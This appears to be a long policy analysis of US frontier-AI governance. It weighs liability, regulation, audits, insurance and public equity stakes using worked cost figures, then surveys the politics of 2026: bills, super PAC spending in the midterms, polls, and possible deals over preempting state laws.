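Disclosure rules and outside audits are valuable because of what other people do with the information, since they don't change the cost of the precaution or the harm it prevents. Under negligence, victims have to prove that the firm lacked reasonable safeguards. If they had a 60 percent chance of proving it, installing the system would save the firm only $4.8 billion, and the firm wouldn't install it. If an audit report raised the chance to 90 percent, the saving would be $7.2 billion, and the firm would install it.

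The same report would help an insurer set the premium, a regulator catch violations and public shareholders decide how to vote, provided it covered the containment system.

A safe harbor could either strengthen or remove the incentive to install the system. If the firm had to install it to qualify, doing so would save the firm $8 billion, as under negligence. If the firm could pass the audit without the system, installing it would save nothing, so a safe harbor based on a weak audit would give the firm less reason to install it than ordinary strict liability would.

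### Combining regulation with liability

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell compares the two approaches on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay, whether victims will sue, and what the system costs to run. The case for liability is that developers usually know more about their models than officials do, and that courts need to act only after someone is hurt. For catastrophes, the limits on what developers can pay and what victims can prove favor regulation.

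Regulators also have trouble fitting one rule to different firms. Suppose a second developer's model could cause only $400 billion of harm, and the same $5 billion system would again cut the risk by half a percentage point, a gain to society of $2 billion. If regulators could not tell the two firms apart, they would require both to install the system because the average gain of $6 billion exceeds its cost, even though at the safer firm it would cost $3 billion more than society gained.

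If both firms had $2 trillion, strict liability would lead the riskier firm to install the system to save $10 billion, while the safer one would decline because it would save only $2 billion. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) found that using both liability and regulation is generally best for this reason. Regulators can set a lower minimum standard when liability pushes the more dangerous firms beyond it.

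That result depends on the firms' ability to pay. In Shavell's model, liability adds nothing to regulation if limited assets or a low chance of a lawsuit weaken it too much. This is true of the invented firm under strict liability, so regulators could not rely on a low standard and would have to require the containment system directly. But the model assumes that every firm obeys the standard. When firms might cheat, liability still helps by reducing what they gain from cheating.

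### When nobody knows the probabilities

In the example, the precaution is worth its cost to society if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.25 percentage points. Under strict liability, the firm would take it only if it lowered the chance by more than 0.625 points. Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophes are so rough that experts could disagree about whether the precaution meets either threshold.

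Firms may underestimate the risk more often than they overestimate it. Trout expects overconfidence in a young industry with optimistic founders. If this firm's managers believed the risk was a tenth of its true size, they would expect to save only $400 million under strict liability or $800 million under negligence. Even if the firm could pay for the entire harm, they would expect to save only $1 billion and would decline.

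An insurer or regulator that made its own estimate could correct this mistake. In an extension of his 1983 model, Shavell shows that regulation can help when firms underestimate a danger that officials know something about. But insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers, so Trout would prefer a single specialized insurer for the major developers, ideally one they own together. A regulator can also overestimate the danger and demand precautions that achieve very little.

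### When rivals are close behind

Suppose installing the system delays the release by a month, and the firm loses $3 billion of business to a competitor. The precaution now costs the firm $8 billion. Under negligence, the firm would only break even by installing the system. Under strict liability, it would install it only if victims could collect more than $1.6 trillion. The cost to society has hardly changed, because the competitor gains most of what the firm loses. A standard that delayed both firms equally would remove much of this extra cost.

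*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) draws on earlier work showing that the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives. It also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the danger of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. They find it harder to hold back together when they can hide their capabilities, which is another reason for outside audits.

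*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the effect of a player's position in the race. But the game was short and simple, and the researchers had not planned in advance the analysis behind the central results. The results are suggestive evidence about how people behave in a game, and weaker evidence about companies, which have boards, lawyers and customers.

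Competition can also make products safer when customers notice the difference. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Those businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, but the developer may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of the improvement. This is most relevant to everyday problems such as toxic answers, because a customer choosing between two chatbots can't see a half-point difference in the risk of a disaster.

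### When reputation matters

A disaster could cost the firm's owners more than the $800 billion a court could seize. If it also destroyed $300 billion of expected future profits, the containment system would save them $5.5 billion under strict liability, and they would install it. Trout criticizes the simple asset-limit model for leaving out such profits. He thinks competition and other pressures may distort safety decisions at least as much as inability to pay does. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

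Concern for its own reputation gives a firm less reason to prevent losses to the rest of the industry. If the disaster would also reduce the value of other AI companies by $1 trillion, the precaution would be worth $5 billion to them, but the firm would receive none of that. Incident reporting also helps, because a firm has less to fear for its reputation if the public cannot find out whose model was responsible.

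### When officials have their own aims

The calculation for a public shareholder assumed that officials would weigh all the harm to the public. But they would face a $2.5 billion cost to the fund this year and a 99 percent chance that nothing would have gone wrong without the precaution, and any credit would probably go to their successors.

The Cato Institute compares a government with a stake in an AI firm to a referee with money on the game. A GeekWire article cites US states' settlement with tobacco companies as a precedent. The settlement money was supposed to fund efforts to reduce smoking, but those efforts now receive only about 3 percent of the states' tobacco revenue. The article proposes that any law creating an AI stake also require the government to sell it on a fixed schedule, perhaps over 10 or 15 years.

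*Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad*, a forum post, calls the conflict-of-interest argument very weak because the economy already depends on AI companies doing well. That is a fair point about a small stake. The government already collects 21 percent of a firm's taxable profits, so a 5 percent stake would add little to its interest in the firm's success, but a 50 percent stake would add much more.

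Officials can also be too cautious. The public would blame them for a disaster caused by a model they approved, but would rarely know what it lost when they blocked a safe one. Liability provides some protection against lax officials because victims can sue even if a regulator approved the model, unless Congress has given the firm a safe harbor.

### The instruments and the four jobs

In the table, a complement makes an instrument work better, while a substitute does enough of the same job that Congress might need only one of the two.

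| Instrument | Share gains | Control or information | Deter harm | Compensate victims | Complement | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive equity stake | Yes | Little | No | No | Binding standard | Profit tax |
| Voting equity stake | Yes | Control, with enough votes | If officials count harm to outsiders | No | Outside audit | Binding standard, for control |
| Profit tax | Yes, once there are profits | No | Hardly | No | Binding standard | Passive stake |
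| Disclosure rule | No | Information from the firm | Through those who use it | No, but provides evidence | Outside audit, liability | None |
| Outside audit | No | Checked information | Through those who use it | No, but provides evidence | Negligence, insurance, binding standard | Government testing |
| Binding standard | No | Control over precautions | If officials choose well and enforce it | No | Outside audit, liability | Negligence, if courts can judge care |
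| Pre-release review with power to block | No | Both | If officials find the risk and act | No | Outside audit | Voting stake, if it can stop a release |
| Liability | No | Some, through lawsuits | Mainly for harm the firm can pay for | Up to the firm's assets | Outside audit, insurance | Binding standard, for deterrence only |
| Compulsory insurance | No | Some, through inspections | If premiums reflect care | Up to the policy limit | Liability, outside audit | Government cover with risk-based premiums |

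## Who backs each instrument and what they trade for it

Few groups support or oppose every instrument. Senator Josh Hawley wants developers to pay for the harm their models cause, while Senator Cynthia Lummis, also a Republican, would protect them from some lawsuits. OpenAI has proposed public shares and higher taxes on capital and asked California for stronger disclosure rules, but its president is a leading donor to a campaign against state AI laws.

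| Instrument | In favor | In favor of a weaker or conditional version | Opposed or doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity stake | Sanders introduced his 50 percent bill (June 2026) | OpenAI discussed giving 5 percent if rivals did the same (July 2026); Trump said "I might" (October 2026) | Microsoft and Meta executives were unenthusiastic (June 2026); David Sacks warned of fusing companies with the state (2026) |
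| Cash tax | OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital (April 2026); Casar and Wyden proposed AI taxes (August 2026) | Amodei would tax AI firms if AI permanently reduced demand for work (June 2026) | Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubted that officials could define a token (2026) |
| Disclosure rule | Governors Newsom (September 2025) and Hochul (March 2026) signed state laws; OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law (August 2026) | Obernolte and Trahan would limit state law in return (July 2026) | The White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development (March 2026); tech investors funded ads against a co-author of New York's law (June 2026) |
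| Mandatory outside audit | Twenty organizations wrote to the Senate (September 2026); Amodei called for mandatory testing (November 2026) | Google, Meta and four other firms promised voluntary audits (September 2026) | The White House was skeptical of strict requirements (June 2026) |
| Compulsory pre-release review | Warner introduced a bill (July 2026); Cantwell published a framework with a large role for government (October 2026) | Trump ordered voluntary reviews (June 2026) | Cruz blocked Warner's second bill (September 2026) |
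| Liability | Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (September 2025); Trahan proposed strict liability (October 2026) | Bessent favored liability without a new statute (September 2026) | Lummis would shield developers that disclose enough (June 2025) |

Google and Meta voluntarily agreed to outside audits, but that doesn't show whether they would accept the same audits as a legal duty. Opponents of a bill may also like parts of it. Unions and consumer advocates rejected the June House draft, Tech Times reported, although it required the outside audits that consumer groups demanded three months later.

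### The September letter to the Senate

Those groups made three demands in the coalition letter of 16 September to Senators John Thune and Chuck Schumer. They want the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards. They want independent evaluators to examine models before companies use them internally as well as before release. They also want states to keep the right to add stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act would meet the demand for independent evaluation and part of the demand for standards, but it would limit state law.

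The signatories that ARI lists range from the conservative Institute for Family Studies to Public Citizen, which sued the AI companies two months later. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, signed as an individual. No union or AI company signed. The letter doesn't mention public shares, taxes or liability, which probably made it easier for such different groups to agree.

### Why Trump and Sanders both like public shares

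In June, reporters pointed out to Trump that Sanders had also proposed public ownership. Trump replied that their voters' economic views "aren't that far apart", according to Cappelletti and Kim. Vice President JD Vance signaled White House support the same month.

Trump and Sanders have different interests, however. Donated shares would let Trump promise the public money without raising a tax, and he can point to the profit on Intel. Sanders mainly wants power over the companies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he wrote that voting shares and board seats would keep "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" from dictating the future of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that after meeting Altman, Sanders called him a "good politician" but said the companies' interests and the public's were not aligned. A 5 percent stake without special powers would suit Trump but give Sanders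 very little of the power he wants.

Sanders wants to pay out the income from AI shares to everyone, whereas income from the government's existing stakes goes back to the government with no set purpose. Fortune (2026) carried a warning that no current rule would direct income from AI shares to people who lose work.

Opponents of Trump's equity stakes are also politically mixed. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) note that Adam Kinzinger and Joe Scarborough, Republicans who oppose Trump, attacked the stakes as communism or socialism, while the left-wing economist Robert Reich compared them to Nazism. Wilkins and Tucker think both sides miss the main question, which is whether the public gets a say in how a few companies change work and public debate. A stake without votes would do little to give the public that say.

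Liability brings together Hawley and Democrats such as Durbin and Murphy because it relies on courts and juries. A conservative who distrusts federal agencies can support it without creating a new agency.

### What the companies fund

Much of the industry's political money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their advertising with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Other donors include the AI company Perplexity and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway. NOTUS (2026) reported that the network and its affiliates raised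 $125 million in the second half of 2025.

The Brockmans gave their own money, so their donation does not show what OpenAI wants. But a lawmaker who hears OpenAI ask California for a stronger law also knows that OpenAI's president is helping to pay for a campaign to override such laws.

Anthropic supports the rival network, Public First. According to WYSU (2026), it gave $20 million in February to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". Gage puts the total by November at $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections. A restricted gift can still free up other donations for campaigns, and Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

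Anthropic's October draft bill would have overridden some state rules. That is consistent with its donations only if the draft's federal safeguards were adequate, and the safety groups that criticized the draft thought they were inadequate.

Meta's spending is harder to establish. An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), counted $1.9 million by 22 June.

### What the money achieved in the 2026 elections

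AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Gage uses another tracker, which had counted $72.3 million by 6 November. Of that, groups that favor stricter rules spent $44.4 million, about 60 percent more than the $27.9 million that Leading the Future's side spent on the industry's campaign for light regulation. The often-quoted total of $250 million also includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent $170 million according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

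The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and Sledge found that $21.3 million of it went to the Democratic primary for one House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to defeat Bores, whom Public First backed, Stan reported. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, but the result may still frighten other state lawmakers.

By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive races in the general election and lost all three. It spent the most, $4.8 million, on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." On the same day, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

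By midsummer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC. But a group can raise its success rate by giving money to candidates who would have won anyway, as White points out. In an analysis published five days before the election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The winners' records should be read with the same caution. The Democrats backed by Public First won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, which suggests that party mattered more than the group's money or message. Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, were also active in the general election, and the latter gets money from AI industry employees and teachers' unions. Every candidate they opposed in that election lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped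 more than 40 House seats, so Gage warns that the effects of the groups' money are hard to separate from those of the Democratic wave.

In one poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and plans to keep spending through 2028.

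### What the new Congress changes

Democratic majorities will control committees, hearings and the schedule in both chambers from January. They can also investigate the administration, negotiate over spending and block nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Without a new law, a committee could demand the confidential framework for the White House's model reviews or question AI executives under oath about incidents.

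Passing a bill will be harder, because most bills need 60 Senate votes and Democrats will hold about 54 seats: the 47 they already had, plus at least seven they took from Republicans. Even a tax passed through reconciliation would face Trump's veto.

The new House will also include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and won his seat with Public First's support. He is likely to oppose replacing SB 53 with a weaker federal law.

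### Polls on specific instruments

Three surveys from June 2026 included questions about particular instruments. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) covered 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Anthropic asked Americans what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity.

| Instrument | Question | Result | Pollster |
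|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Require companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems | 89 percent support | Verasight |
| Outside audit | Require review by "independent, third-party evaluators before deployment" | 89 percent support | Verasight |
| Power to block a release | Let the federal government block a system "found to pose a risk" | 81 percent support | Verasight |
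| Equity stake | Require AI companies to transfer 50 percent of their stock to a public fund | 69 percent support; 64 percent with Sanders's name attached | Verasight |
| Pre-release review | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65 percent required, 22 percent voluntary | AI Policy Institute |
| Liability | Hold AI companies legally liable for harm | 47 percent ranked it among the most effective actions | Anthropic |

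Support for the first three barely differs by party. *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (Verasight, 2026) found, for example, that 83 percent of Democrats and 80 percent of Republicans would let the government block a risky system. But the question doesn't specify how serious the risk must be or who would judge it, so a supporter of Anthropic's draft and a supporter of Warner's bills could both answer yes. Verasight also offered no "not sure" option on these questions, which tends to raise support.

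Support for public shares fell five points when Sanders's name appeared, but that could be chance, since each half of the sample has a margin of error of about four points. Support fell further among Republicans, from 59 to 48 percent, but those groups were smaller and so have larger margins of error. The pollsters did not mention any effect on retirement accounts or investment in the question.

CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey in which people read short arguments for and against each of 79 economic policies. Most of the policies kept majority support despite the opposing arguments, but help with jobs and training did significantly better than taxes or public ownership. Casar's bill would tax AI to pay for jobs, so its spending may be easier to defend than the tax.

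The liability result has a similar gap because "legally liable" could mean negligence or strict liability, and the outcome of many cases depends on which standard applies.

General worry about AI is an even weaker guide to which bill people would support. Bull (2026) reports in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 percent of Americans told AP-NORC in October that AI was developing too fast. In an August survey by JUST Capital, 21 percent of people who supported a pause most wanted action on privacy and data security, 20 percent on safety or loss of control, and 10 percent on jobs, while 23 percent named no specific concern. The FRONTIER Act would do little about privacy, and a token tax would do little about loss of control.

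The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 68 percent of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Those respondents could want anything from a published safety plan to a ban.

### State law for a federal standard

In the most common bargain, companies accept federal duties and states give up some of their own rules. Large developers gain most, because the federal duties would cost them little compared with the benefit of avoiding fifty sets of rules. If an outside audit cost Anthropic $20 million a year, that would equal about five hours of revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. Members of Congress who want federal safety rules gain votes from colleagues who would otherwise oppose any regulation.

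State officials lose authority, and their residents lose protection if the federal rules are weak or officials don't enforce them.

The public may be more open to this bargain than its opponents suggest. The AI Policy Institute calls preemption the weakest proposal it tested, because only 16 percent of voters would bar states from regulating AI. Another 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 50 percent would let them regulate until Congress passes federal legislation. The institute combines those last two groups and concludes that 70 percent want states to keep some authority, but one could equally add the 50 percent to the 16 percent and conclude that 66 percent would accept federal rules in place of state ones. The question did not cover what voters would want if the federal law were weaker.

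In a separate Annenberg survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, 52 percent wanted the federal government to lead on AI regulation and 15 percent wanted the states to. This does not settle the matter either, because people who want the federal government to lead could also support letting California do more.

### Shares for lighter regulation

Nobody has publicly offered the government shares in return for lighter rules, but critics expect it because shareholders could recover the cost. If OpenAI gave away 5 percent of its stock, its other owners would break even once the deal raised the company's value by about 5.3 percent, or $66 billion at the November valuation. Faster approvals or protection from export controls could plausibly be worth that much. Under the Sanders bill, the company's value would have to double for them to break even.

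The owners and the Treasury would gain from such a deal. Competitors without one could face stricter treatment, and people exposed to the company's risks would lose protection. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that the government might also tolerate the exploitation of workers and users. Citizens would receive a little money as shareholders but might lose more as workers or customers.

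### Disclosure for protection from lawsuits

Lummis's RISE Act offers developers the clearest trade, which is protection from lawsuits in exchange for disclosure. Suppose lawsuits over a diagnostic tool would cost its developer $50 million a year, and the documents the bill requires would cost $1 million a year. If the bill blocked all of those lawsuits, the developer would save $49 million a year. Doctors would learn more about the tool, but they or their insurers would face more of the claims.

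A patient harmed by an AI tool's error might have nobody to sue, even if the doctor is insured, because a doctor who reasonably relied on the tool may not have been negligent. Anthropic rejected a safe harbor for companies that follow federal rules in its June framework, which suggests that at least one large developer does not consider this protection essential to a deal.

### Speed for consensus

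Congress can pass a narrow bill sooner or spend longer on one that more groups accept. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, told CNBC that lawmakers should settle the rules "now and urgently". An early federal law would benefit the group's donors if it overrode state rules before more states passed them. It could also give the public its first binding federal protections.

Gold reported that Cantwell had publicly raised concerns about the Senate talks by 9 September. If Democrats wait until January, they can write a stronger first draft themselves. States also gain from the delay, because New York's law takes effect on 1 January and Congress would then have to override a law already in force.

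While Congress waits, a model that a federal rule would have stopped could harm people. But a weak law passed quickly could last for years, because strengthening it would again take 60 votes in the Senate.
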